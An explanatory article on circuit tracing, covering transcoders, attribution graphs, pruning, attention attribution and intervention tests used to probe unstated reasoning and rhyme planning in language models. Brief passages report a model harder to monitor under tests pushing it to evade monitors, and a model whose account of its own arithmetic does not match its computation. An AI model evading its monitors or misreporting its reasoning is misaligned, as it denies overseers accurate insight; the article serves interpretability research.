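# Circuit tracing as evidence for multi-step reasoning and planning inside language models

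## What it means to look for reasoning steps inside a language model

Circuit tracing is a method for studying how a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, computes its output. It is part of mechanistic interpretability, the effort to reverse-engineer trained neural networks into parts and steps that a person can follow. Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, published the method in March 2025 in two companion papers. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

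The second paper draws two conclusions that bear on whether such models reason. One is that the model can work out a fact that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, and use it to reach the answer. The other is that the model can choose a word several words before writing it, and shape the text in between to lead to it. Each finding could have a more mundane explanation, and ruling that out requires some knowledge of what happens between prompt and output.

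### From a prompt to the next token

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which may be a word, a fragment of a word or a special character. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next in existing text. This objective, called next-token prediction, does not explicitly reward knowing facts or planning. To write a sentence, the software picks a token using the model's probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

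Ameisen and colleagues gave a small 18-layer model the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and the model completed the invented acronym with "DAG". This model's tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, marks capitals with a separate "Caps Lock" token, so the three letters are a single token, "dag". The model therefore has to work out all three initials before it writes any of them.

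First, a lookup table turns each token of the prompt into a vector, a long list of numbers. From then on every position in the prompt has its own running vector, which researchers call the residual stream. The model's layers sit one above another, and each reads from the residual stream and adds its results back in. Leaving out a rescaling step (normalisation), a typical layer makes two updates to the vector x at a given position:

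x → x + attention(x and the vectors at earlier positions)

x → x + MLP(x)

Only the attention step moves information between positions. Several attention heads carry it out in parallel. Each head computes a set of weights, called its attention pattern, over the current and earlier positions, and copies a weighted mixture of what those positions hold into the current one. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works within one position and contains many neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector, passes it through a simple nonlinear function, and adds its own fixed direction to the stream in proportion to the result.

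In the acronym example, heads at the final position bring in information from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". MLPs there amplify it into signals that favour a token with D first, A second and G third, which together favour "dag". Other signals indicate that the text is in the middle of an acronym and that the N is already there. "National" contributes very little directly to the output. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly influences where the heads read from, which their method does not explain.

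After the last layer, the model compares the vector at the final position with a direction for every token in its vocabulary. This gives one score per token, the logit, and the probabilities follow from the logits:

p(token) = exp(logit of that token) ÷ sum of exp(logit) over all tokens

If the logit for "dag" is 3 higher than a competitor's, "dag" comes out about 20 times as likely, since exp(3) is roughly 20.

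A forward pass is one run of the model from input tokens to output logits. Information only moves up the layers during a pass, so a result that first appears in layer 15 cannot feed a computation in layer 5. Two-step reasoning within a pass must therefore finish the first step early enough to leave layers for the second. Later token positions can also use information computed at earlier ones, so what the model computes at the end of one line of verse remains available while it writes the next.

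A model can get around the limit on depth by writing out intermediate results. Once a result is in the text, the next forward pass can build on it from the first layer. This written working is called a chain of thought, and companies train their reasoning models to produce a lot of it. When Lindsey and colleagues describe a model reasoning "in its head", they mean steps that happen within a forward pass without being written out.

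Unwritten reasoning steps matter for oversight because developers monitor their models partly by reading chains of thought. In its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor, based largely on tests that pushed it to evade its monitors. OpenAI concluded that auditors need techniques that go beyond the chain of thought. A November 2026 study by OpenAI researchers, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that models that predict text better also reason better without writing anything down.

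Asking a model how it reached an answer can't replace looking inside it, because its explanation may not match its computation. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59, and it correctly answered 95. When they asked how it got the answer, it described the standard school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1, and adding the tens. But their trace showed one pathway estimating the rough size of the sum while another computed the last digit, 5. They think the model learned to add and to describe addition separately, and learned the descriptions by imitating explanations in its training text.

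### Why researchers read features instead of neurons

Neurons are the obvious parts of a language model to inspect, but a typical neuron is polysemantic, meaning it responds to many seemingly unrelated things. Researchers can therefore learn little from its activity alone about which of them is present. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a model has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons that it also uses for other concepts.

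In a toy example, two neurons can represent three concepts if each concept has a direction in the plane, 120 degrees from the other two, such as (1, 0) for A, (−0.5, 0.87) for B and (−0.5, −0.87) for C. The first neuron then helps represent all three concepts, so no single label fits it. We can still test for a concept by projecting the neurons' activity onto its direction and counting negative results as zero. If only A is present, the test gives 1 for A and 0 for B and C. If A and B are both present, it gives 0.5 for each. The scheme works tolerably when few concepts are active at once, and a space with thousands of dimensions has room for a great many directions that barely interfere.

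Sparse dictionaries are an attempt to undo the mixing. The standard version, the sparse autoencoder, is a small extra network that researchers train on activations, the numbers they record inside the model as it processes text. For an activation vector x it computes

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b) and x̂ = W_dec f

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises

|x − x̂|² + λ Σ f_i

The first term penalises poor reconstruction of x, and the second penalises every active entry of f, so the network learns to describe each x with only a few of them. Each entry is a feature, and the matching column of W_dec is the direction it adds to the reconstruction. The dictionary can hold far more features than the model has neurons, which is necessary if the model stores features in superposition. Researchers label a feature by reading the passages of text on which it is active.

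In October 2023, Anthropic researchers used a sparse autoencoder in this way on a single-layer transformer in *Towards Monosemanticity*. Nearly all language models are transformers. By March 2025, Lindsey and colleagues had a dictionary of 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku, built with transcoders, a related kind of network that imitates what an MLP does to its input. In such dictionaries, only roughly a hundred features are active at any one position, few enough for a person to start reading them.

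Features are less well defined than the algebra suggests, and Lindsey and colleagues themselves call the notion fuzzy. For example, in a later joint review by researchers at Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe how models find a rhyme for "bent". Alongside dedicated features for "-ent" rhymes, the models appear to use features for words that end in "-nt", in "-en" and even in "-es". The models may really combine several rough cues, or the dictionary may have split one clean concept into odd pieces. The reviewers could not yet tell which, and the same doubt applies to any account that describes a model's reasoning in terms of features.

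### Two claims and their rivals

The claim about unstated facts concerns prompts such as "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Austin". A person who didn't immediately know the answer would first work out that Dallas is in Texas, then recall that the capital of Texas is Austin. The model might do the same within a single forward pass. Alternatively, it might have memorised the association because Dallas, "capital" and Austin appear close together often enough in its training text, in which case it would not use Texas as an intermediate step.

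The derivation and recall accounts predict the same output, so a correct answer is not evidence for either. If the model derives the answer, it forms an internal representation of Texas because the prompt mentions Dallas, and the answer depends on that representation. Replacing it with the representation of another U.S. state should change the answer to that state's capital. If the model only recalls the answer, the replacement should make no difference. Both accounts can also be true of the same prompt. Every component adds its output to the same residual stream, so a derived "Austin" and a memorised "Austin" can both raise the same logit, and the question is then how much each contributes.

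Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the line of code "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27, although the intermediate result, 9, appears nowhere in the text. Lindsey and colleagues found in their trace that the features for "4 + 5" pushed the model towards writing 9 by default. When other features represented a multiplication still to come, the "4 + 5" features also fed the computation that led to 27. A representation of 9 inside the model could therefore be the answer it is about to write or a step towards another answer, and we can tell which only from the representation's connections.

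The evidence that the model plans later words comes from rhyming couplets. Lindsey and colleagues gave the model a first line that ended in "grab it", and it wrote a second line that ended in "rabbit". They argue that the model represents candidate rhyme words before it begins the second line, and that these candidates influence the words leading up to the rhyme. Improvisation could also explain the couplet, if the model writes a sensible line one word at a time and only at the end picks a word that fits both the meaning and the rhyme.

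The finished couplet again looks the same whether the model planned the rhyme or improvised it. Even a line that leads naturally into its rhyme is weak evidence of planning, because words about hunger and carrots make "rabbit" more likely even if nothing in the model represented "rabbit" beforehand. If the model improvises, information about the final word should have its effect near that word, whereas if it plans, that information should have an effect from much earlier and also influence the words in between. Here, "planning" and "reasoning" describe which internal states cause which outputs and imply nothing about awareness.

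### Finding information and showing that the model uses it

A common way to look for something like Texas inside a model is to use a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's activations. Researchers run the model on many prompts, record the activation vector x at some layer and position, and fit a direction w and an offset b so that the sign of w·x + b separates the prompts that involve Texas from the rest. If the probe classifies new prompts accurately, the information is present at that layer and position in a form that a weighted sum can pick out. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues list honesty, coordinates in space and time, and the state of a game among the things researchers have found with probes.

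Finding information inside a model doesn't show that the model uses it. When a prompt mentions Dallas, the model probably represents information about Texas because it helps predict many possible continuations, but the model may still produce "Austin" through a memorised link that doesn't use that information. The probe may also have learned to detect something other than what was intended. If all the Texas prompts mention a Texan city, a probe can score well by recognising a handful of cities. Similarly, if the first line of a rhyming verse ends in "grab it", a probe can do better than chance at guessing the last word of the second line from the sound alone, whether or not the model has planned anything for that line.

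To show that a model uses a piece of information, researchers change an activation in the middle of a forward pass and observe the effect on the output. They may remove a component (ablation), replace an activation with the one from a different prompt (activation patching), or add a multiple of some direction, x → x + αv (steering). If the model was relying on that information, its output should change in a predictable way.

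Lindsey and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku gives the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The model answers correctly in all three languages, and each time a group of "antonym" features is active in the middle layers at the last position. The researchers suppressed that group and substituted a group of "synonym" features taken from an English prompt. The model then produced a synonym of "small" in whichever language the prompt used. Later features that favour "large" weakened, while earlier features did not change. This is much better evidence than a probe's accuracy, because the intervention changed the operation without changing the language.

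The intervention also has a weakness that recurs in this literature. It added the synonym features at six times their natural strength, and the output switched only at about four times. Features that strong may put the model into states it never reaches on ordinary text, and its behaviour in those states is a poor guide to how it normally works. Failed interventions are also ambiguous. If removing a representation changes nothing, the model may not have been using it, or a second route may have supplied the same answer.

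Probes and targeted interventions are limited in practice because researchers have to guess what to look for. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues call such methods supervised, in contrast to unsupervised methods, which find candidates nobody had named in advance. Circuit tracing, an unsupervised method, produces a map of which features influenced which others on one prompt. Researchers treat that map as a set of hypotheses to test by intervening in the original model.

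## How an attribution graph is built

Sparse autoencoders reveal which features are present in a model's activations, but not how the model computes one feature from another. An MLP connects its input features to its output features through thousands of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so the strength of the link between two features depends on what else the input contains. Circuit tracing avoids this problem by replacing the MLPs with networks whose connections are easier to follow.

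### Transcoders

In 2024, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, tested such a network, the transcoder, on models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. A transcoder has the same form as a sparse autoencoder, but it takes the input x of an MLP and learns to produce the MLP's output instead of reconstructing x. If TC(x) is the transcoder's output and f_i are the activations of its features, training minimises

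|MLP(x) − TC(x)|² + λ Σ f_i

Each feature has an encoder vector (a row of W_enc), which determines how strongly the feature activates on the input, and a decoder vector (a column of W_dec), which it adds to the output in proportion to that activation.

Now take two transcoder features at the same token, one in an earlier layer and one in a later layer. Leaving aside anything that passes through attention or through other features, the earlier one contributes

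(activation of the earlier feature) × (its decoder vector · the later feature's encoder vector)

The activation depends on the prompt, but the dot product is a constant that researchers can calculate from the weights. They can also calculate dot products with the vectors for the tokens in the model's vocabulary. For one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 small, the tokens with the largest direct effect included "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests that the feature responds to Polish surnames.

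Transcoder features were about as easy to understand as the older autoencoder features. In a blind comparison on one layer of the model Pythia-410M, Dunefsky and colleagues found a clear pattern in 41 of 50 transcoder features and 38 of 50 autoencoder features.

### Letting a feature write to many layers

Models often represent the same information again in successive layers. Using a separate transcoder for each layer, Ameisen and colleagues found a path of length seven made up entirely of Copenhagen features on the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". One likely reason is that in many models the numbers in the residual stream grow from layer to layer, so the model has to keep amplifying earlier information or later additions will outweigh it.

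A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can represent such a chain with a single feature. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer, and then adds to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If x_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, the activations of the features at that layer are

a_ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc,ℓ x_ℓ)

where JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. The CLT's estimate of the MLP output at layer ℓ adds up contributions from the features at that layer and every layer below:

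ŷ_ℓ = W_dec,1→ℓ a_1 + W_dec,2→ℓ a_2 + … + W_dec,ℓ→ℓ a_ℓ

Here W_dec,1→ℓ holds the vectors that layer 1 features add to the MLP output at layer ℓ, and so on. Training minimises the sum of a reconstruction loss and a sparsity penalty:

Σ_ℓ |ŷ_ℓ − y_ℓ|² + λ Σ_ℓ Σ_i tanh(c · |d_ℓ,i| · a_ℓ,i)

In the first part, y_ℓ is the true output of the MLP at layer ℓ, so the CLT has to match every layer and not just the model's final answer. In the second part, a_ℓ,i is the activation of feature i at layer ℓ, and d_ℓ,i is all of that feature's decoder vectors joined into one vector. Multiplying the activation by the length of this vector ensures that training can't lower the penalty just by shrinking activations and enlarging decoder vectors. The function tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so a strongly active feature adds little more to the penalty than a moderately active one, and the penalty roughly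 counts active features. The constant c sets how quickly tanh levels off, and λ sets how much sparsity matters relative to accuracy.

Graphs made with cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) have shorter paths than graphs made with per-layer transcoders. For one analogy about capital cities, the average path length from prompt to output was 2.3 with a CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. Shorter paths are easier to read, but the CLT may merge steps that the original model performs separately.

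Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs with up to 10 million features for their 18-layer model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest CLT for the 18-layer model has an average of 88 features active per token, and the largest for Haiku has 235. The reconstruction error, as a share of the variation in the MLP outputs, was about 11.5% for the 18-layer model and 21.7% for Haiku, nearly twice as high even though Haiku's CLT has three times as many features.

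Training a CLT takes a lot of computing because each feature needs a separate decoder vector for every later layer. The researchers trained the largest ones on about 3 billion tokens for the small model and 16 billion for Haiku, but don't report how much computing either took. For Gemma 2, a family of open-weight models from Google, they estimate that training a CLT with 2 million features for the 2-billion-parameter version would take roughly 210 hours on an H100, a data-centre chip. Training one with 5 million features for the 9-billion-parameter version would take about 3,844 hours. Researchers outside Anthropic can use open-source software for this work. *CLT-Forge* (2026) introduced a library for training CLTs, and *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) introduced one for building and testing the graphs.

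It's also unclear whether researchers need the dictionary. Ameisen and colleagues compared CLTs with the model's own neurons, ignoring weakly active ones, and found that the neurons did much worse on all their measures. But Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons can describe a computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoder features, and built a circuit-tracing method that uses neurons directly.

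### Making the copy exact on one prompt

The replacement model uses the CLT's estimates in place of the MLP outputs and keeps the original attention layers. Errors in one layer distort the input to the next. Even with the largest CLT, the replacement for the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts.

A copy that so often gives a different answer is a poor guide to how the original reached a particular one. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt they study. They first run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns and the numbers by which it divides when it rescales its vectors (the normalisation denominators). In the local replacement model, these are constants. They also work out how far the CLT's estimate is from the true MLP output at every layer and position, and add the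 difference back:

MLP output = CLT estimate + error

All the activations and logits now match the original exactly on that prompt. The error terms guarantee this, so the match is not evidence that the two models reach the answer in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues compare the construction to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point but can diverge from it elsewhere.

Each error term becomes an error node in the attribution graph. An error node can affect other nodes, but it has no incoming edges and no readable meaning, because the researchers obtained it by subtraction. Any path traced back to one stops there. For example, when the researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for malware, using jumbled spelling and capitals, it refused. Nearly all the nodes on the jumbled words were error nodes, and the researchers could not trace what had activated the features behind the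 refusal. They did not find this surprising, because such text is unlike most of the CLT's training data.

### What an edge measures

Besides error nodes, an attribution graph contains nodes for the tokens of the prompt, the features active at each position, and the possible output tokens. The edge from a feature s to a later node t has the value

A(s→t) = a_s × w(s→t)

where a_s is the activation of s, and w(s→t) is the virtual weight, the amount that one unit of s adds to the input of t. The original model has no single weight that corresponds to it. Instead, w(s→t) adds up the effects of every route from s to t that doesn't pass through another feature. At each layer along a route, the information either stays where it is in the residual stream or moves to another token through an attention head. If a route goes through one head, its contribution for each of the decoder vectors of s is

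(attention weight) × (encoder vector of t · (head matrix × decoder vector of s))

The head matrix, which researchers call the OV (output-value) circuit, is a fixed linear transformation that the head applies to whatever it copies. Since s may write to several layers below t, its virtual weight includes the routes from each of those layers.

Edges in this form have a useful property. The pre-activation of t, which is its value before the JumpReLU threshold, is the sum of its incoming edges:

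h_t = Σ_s A(s→t)

This follows because the vector that t reads from the residual stream is the sum of everything that tokens, features and error nodes have added to it. The encoder of t takes a weighted sum of that vector's entries, which gives the same result as weighting each source's contribution separately and adding the results. Copying by attention heads and rescaling would normally prevent this separation, because both depend on the rest of the input, but in the local replacement model they are multiplications by constants. We can therefore divide any feature's activity exactly among its sources.

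### A small graph with invented numbers

Suppose a model completes "The French word for cat is" with "chat". All the features and numbers in this example are invented. A "French" feature is active at the word "French", and a "cat" feature and a weaker "pets" feature are active at "cat". At the last position, a "say chat" feature promotes the answer. The example also includes one error node.

| Node | Activation | Edge to "say chat" | Edge to the logit for "chat" | Total influence |
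| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "French" | 2 | 2 × 0.7 = 1.4 | none | 0.26 |
| "cat" | 3 | 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 | 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 | 0.56 |
| "pets" | 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 | 0.06 |
| Error node | – | 0.6 | none | 0.11 |
| "say chat" | 4 | – | 4 × 0.75 = 3.0 | 0.75 |

The edges into "say chat" add up to 4.0. If its threshold is below 4.0, its activation is also 4.0. The edges into the logit happen to add up to 4.0 as well, and "say chat" supplies 3.0 of that, or 75%.

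The total influence of "cat" is the sum of its influence along two paths. The direct path supplies 0.9 of the logit's 4.0 units of input, or 22.5%. On the indirect path, "cat" supplies 45% of the input to "say chat", which supplies 75% of the input to the logit. This path therefore adds 45% of 75%, or about 34%, for a total of 56%. The "French" feature has only an indirect path, which contributes 35% of 75%, or 26%. The last column adds up to 1.75 instead of 1 because a path through two nodes counts towards both.

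Suppose we keep the most influential nodes, up to 90% of that total. We keep "say chat", "cat" and "French", which reach exactly 90%, and drop the error node and "pets". If we had looked only at direct edges to the output, we would have kept "pets" and dropped "French", even though "French" has about four times the influence. The smaller graph accounts for less of the input to "say chat", since the remaining nodes supply 3.2 of the 4.0 units that activate it.

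### Pruning a real graph

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. To prune it, Ameisen and colleagues apply the same calculation to the whole graph. They take the absolute value of every edge and divide it by the sum for all edges into the same node, which gives a matrix N of shares. N² then contains the influence along paths with two edges, N³ along paths with three edges, and so on. The total over paths of every length is

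N + N² + N³ + … = (I − N)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. If the graph includes several possible output tokens, they weight each by its probability. Because of the absolute values, a node that strongly opposes the answer counts as much as one that strongly supports it.

By default, the procedure keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, and then the edges that account for about 98% of what remains. The researchers call these thresholds arbitrary and chose them by hand to make the graphs manageable. The reduced graph typically has about ten times fewer nodes and 500 times fewer edges, but explains 20% less of the behaviour.

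A completeness score measures that loss. It is the average share of each node's input that comes from nodes the graph explains, with more weight given to influential nodes. Pruned nodes count as unexplained. On one acronym prompt, the default pruning setting left 55 nodes and a completeness of 0.70, while a less strict setting left 236 nodes and a completeness of 0.87.

The replacement score, a more demanding measure, is the fraction of the influence on the output that can be traced back to the tokens of the prompt rather than to error nodes. For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", completed with "telephone", the unpruned CLT graph scored 0.80 on completeness but 0.61 on replacement. So even before pruning, 39% of the influence started from error nodes.

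Per-layer transcoders scored 0.37 on replacement for the same prompt, which suggests a strong advantage for CLTs. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) reports a much smaller advantage, an average gain of 0.04 over comparable per-layer transcoders across 100 prompts. It tests a newer kind of CLT that can divide a fixed number of active features unevenly among the layers. The advantage of writing across layers evidently depends on how researchers train the two kinds of transcoder.

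Neither score accounts for features that matter because they are inactive. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that promote declining to answer, and features for familiar people suppress them. When the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, it does so partly because these "can't answer" features are inactive, but the graph includes only active features. The researchers found the "can't answer" features by comparing prompts about known people with prompts about invented ones such as "Michael Batkin". They can add inactive features to a graph by hand, but they first need to suspect which ones matter.

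### Reading the acronym graph

In the pruned graph for "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", three paths of features, one from each word, carry the signals that favour D, A and G in the right places. For example, features for "Analytics" feed a feature that promotes tokens with A as the second letter, which Ameisen and colleagues label "say _A". That feature contributes to "say DA_", and then to "say DAG" and the output. These intermediate features are in layer 13 or later. The words also have direct edges to the output, which represent information that attention heads carry there without help from later MLPs.

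Each of these labels refers to a supernode, a group of features that the researchers treat as one. Three different features are active on "Digital", and each responds to the word in different contexts or with different capitalisation. For this prompt, only the word's first letter matters, and all three features have positive edges to the same later nodes, so it makes sense to group them. The "say D_" supernode contains six features, while "say _A" contains only one. When the researchers suppressed the features for a word, the features for its first letter also weakened, as expected from the graph.

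Researchers label a feature by looking at the text on which it is active and the output tokens it promotes. Early-layer features often respond to a particular word, and late-layer features often promote one, so both are fairly easy to label. Middle-layer features are more abstract, and labeling them may also require looking at their connections in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from labels that software had suggested, but generally found human labels more reliable.

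People also mislabel features. In their study of addition, the researchers could check each feature on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, and they found that some labels they had based on text alone were wrong. They thought one feature represented sums ending in 5, but it actually responds to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. A label like "Michael Jordan" can't be checked against a complete set of cases, and the supernode with that name includes a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to him.

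The need for supernodes may be a sign that the dictionary divides things up too finely. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a general "say during" feature that was active on all of them. They found none, and the features became more specific as the CLT got larger. Grouping features by hand fixes this for one prompt, but makes it harder to tell whether the model uses the same mechanism on another. Ameisen and colleagues did not measure how coherent their groups were, and left readers to judge. A published diagram with a few boxes therefore includes someone's interpretation of the calculation as well as the calculation itself.

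### Grouping features automatically

An experienced researcher may need about two hours to read a single graph. Ameisen and colleagues tried several ways to group features automatically, but none produced all the groups they needed. More recent methods group features more successfully by using their behavior on other prompts or their roles in the graph.

Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, have a language model write a few extra prompts about the concepts in the original prompt, then record where each feature is most active across these extra prompts. If a feature always peaks on "Texas", their rules treat it as a Texas feature. If a feature in the later half of the model peaks on words like "is" and "the" just before "Austin", they call it "Say (Austin)". Features with the same role and name form a supernode.

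For a Gemma 2 2B prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the automatic method grouped 458 of the graph's 1,182 features into eight supernodes, with a completeness score of 0.83 and a replacement score of 0.53. A manually annotated graph for the same prompt used only 21 features in five supernodes, with a completeness score of 0.70 and a replacement score of 0.30. The automatic version explains more, partly because it includes about twenty times as many features.

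Birardi and Paulo also tested whether the groups causally affect the model's answer. In prompts about cities in the other 49 states, they suppressed the features for the original city, state and capital, and amplified those for Dallas, Texas and Austin. This changed the answer to Austin in 40 of 49 cases with their groups and in 38 with the human-made groups for Dallas. Random features from the same layers never changed the answer to Austin, and influential features chosen without regard to their labels did so in 6 cases. With their groups, swaps between all pairs of states succeeded 72.8% of the time, but swaps in a similar test about painters' first names succeeded only 18.9% of the time.

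The controls show that the labeled features have the right content, but they are weaker evidence that each group plays the role its name implies. Birardi and Paulo counted a success if any combination of city, state and capital features worked, and they searched for a strength at which it did. Some of those combinations include features that directly promote the new answer, and amplifying these could change the output regardless of what the model normally does with "Texas".

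Other methods group features by different criteria. *ADAG* (2026) describes each feature by the inputs that activate it and the outputs it affects, and avoids grouping features that push the output in opposite directions. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026), GPT-5 mini groups and labels the features. This method ignores each feature's layer, position and connections to other features, and the evidence for it so far comes from one model and a small set of tasks.

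### Explaining where the model attends

The local replacement model treats attention patterns as constants, so its graphs show what information moved between tokens but not why. In the invented example, the weight of 0.7 from "French" to "say chat" depends on how strongly attention heads at the last position attended to "French", but the graph doesn't explain why they attended to it that strongly.

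On some prompts, an attribution graph misses the most important part of the computation. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". In the graph, the main edges go straight from the first "Sally" to the answer, which shows only that the model wrote "Sally" because the word appeared earlier. Induction heads, already known from smaller models, can do this kind of copying by attending to the word that followed an earlier occurrence of the current word, here "Aunt". Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their graph misses this mechanism entirely, even though older methods could find it.

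Anthropic's researchers had been looking for ways to break attention into simpler parts. *Progress on Attention* (Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues) described preliminary experiments on attention superposition, the possibility that models spread one attentional behaviour over several heads. In July 2025, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues) presented a way to add explanations of attention to the graphs.

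The method relies on how a head decides where to attend. For the current position q and an earlier position k, the head computes a score from the vectors at both:

score = x_q · W_QK x_k

where W_QK is a fixed matrix for that head. A softmax then turns the scores for all positions into the attention pattern. Suppose a dictionary describes x_q as a sum of features with activations a_i and directions u_i, and x_k as a sum of features with activations b_j and directions v_j. Apart from terms that involve errors and biases, the score is then

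score = Σ_i Σ_j a_i b_j (u_i · W_QK v_j)

Each term measures how much a pair of features, one at each position, raises or lowers the score. This is called a QK attribution, for query and key, the usual names for the two sides. *Decomposing the QK circuit with bilinear sparse dictionary* points out that listing the features on each side separately would leave out how they interact.

At the second "Aunt", Kamath and colleagues found that the heads that copy "Sally" attend partly to any name and partly to the name of an aunt or uncle. Other heads had already given the first "Sally" the information that the preceding word was "Aunt". To test this, they selected between 3% and 10% of the model's heads and reduced the "name of aunt/uncle" features on "Sally" only in the calculation of where those heads attend. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts.

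The researchers also needed to know which heads were responsible for each edge. With a CLT, an edge can span many layers, and the number of possible chains of heads grows exponentially with the number of layers it spans. They therefore went back to sparse autoencoders, with one for the residual stream at each layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer and is easy to divide among the heads. However, this gives up the linear connections through MLPs that were the reason for using transcoders, and the edges may hold only for the prompt being studied.

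This method still leaves some gaps. When Claude 3.5 Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the year in which the Second World War ended, Kamath and colleagues found that certain heads attend to options with an active "correct answer" feature. Suppressing that feature on the right option and adding it to a wrong one changed the model's choice. But they could not fully trace how the model had identified 1945 as correct, because error nodes hid the inputs from other tokens. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) later used the same approach to study why the model sometimes chooses a wrong option. QK attributions also explain each attention score separately, but the softmax makes positions compete, so researchers may have to inspect the scores of all the other words by hand to find out why a head attended to one.

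Another approach is to replace attention as well as the MLPs. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025), researchers trained sparse substitutes for attention heads and combined them with transcoders in a two-layer model. They recovered a graph of induction but found little else of interest in such a limited model. The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University has since built what it calls complete replacement models. The Neuronpedia website can now generate these graphs, which include nodes for attention, for the open-weight model Qwen3-1.7B, according to its *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*.

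Other researchers decompose the query and key calculation without training features on activations. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits the weight matrices into simpler parts and studies how pairs of those parts interact. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) introduces a method that needs no additional training.

Researchers can also change the model to make its attention easier to trace. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025), further training made most connections between tokens exactly zero. Graphs of the retrained model needed 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer attention heads than graphs of ordinary GPT-2 to account for 90% of the measured effect. But those graphs describe the retrained model, and the original may have reached the same outputs in a different way.

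## How a traced step is tested by changing it

An attribution graph exactly describes the local replacement model on one prompt. That model matches the original exactly on the prompt but may work differently inside, so the graph is only a hypothesis about the original. Researchers test it by changing a feature inside the original model and checking whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts.

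Ameisen and colleagues use the term mechanistic faithfulness for how similarly the two models respond to such changes. Training doesn't guarantee it, because a CLT learns to match MLP outputs on its training text, and even a perfect match there could come from a function that behaves differently elsewhere. A CLT may also merge steps, as it did with the chain of Copenhagen features. In the per-layer version, those features activate a Denmark feature, and the Copenhagen and Denmark features then reinforce each other. If this also happens in the original model, the CLT's graph is wrong about the mechanism.

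### Changing a feature in the original model

Suppose a feature has activation a, and each unit of activation adds the vector d_ℓ to the MLP output at layer ℓ. To multiply the activation by M, researchers replace the MLP output y_ℓ with

y_ℓ + (M − 1) × a × d_ℓ

at every layer in a chosen range. Setting M to 0 removes the feature's contribution, and setting it to −1 reverses it. To insert a feature that was inactive on the prompt, they add its vectors multiplied by an activation of their choice. The rest of the MLP output stays the same, including the part that the CLT failed to reconstruct.

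The researchers calculate these altered outputs once, from the original run, and fix the outputs of the MLPs in the range at those values. Above the range, the MLPs run normally and can respond to the change. Ameisen and colleagues call this constrained patching, and it avoids counting an effect twice. For example, a feature might write to layers 2 and 3, while the MLP in layer 3 also responds to the output of layer 2. Adding the feature's vectors at both layers during a normal run would then change layer 3 once directly and again through layer 2.

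Changing a whole range of layers matters because an edge in the graph adds up what a feature writes at several layers. A change at one layer would test only part of the edge. The researchers also fix the attention patterns at their original values, as they are in the graph. This makes the comparison fair, but it means the experiment can't show how the change would have affected where the model attends.

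Constrained patching also makes some of the graph's predictions come true automatically. Suppose the graph shows feature A activating feature B, B activating C, and C promoting a token. With attention fixed, suppressing A is almost certain to weaken B, because A's vectors affect B's input through the same fixed calculation in both models. C and the token may not respond, either because mechanisms missing from the graph outweigh the effect or because the original model has no such chain, so their responses are the real test. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat changes in the model's output as the most important evidence.

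Iterative patching instead recalculates the features inside the range so they can respond to the change. This captures more of the indirect effects, but errors build up as the CLT repeatedly encodes and decodes the activations.

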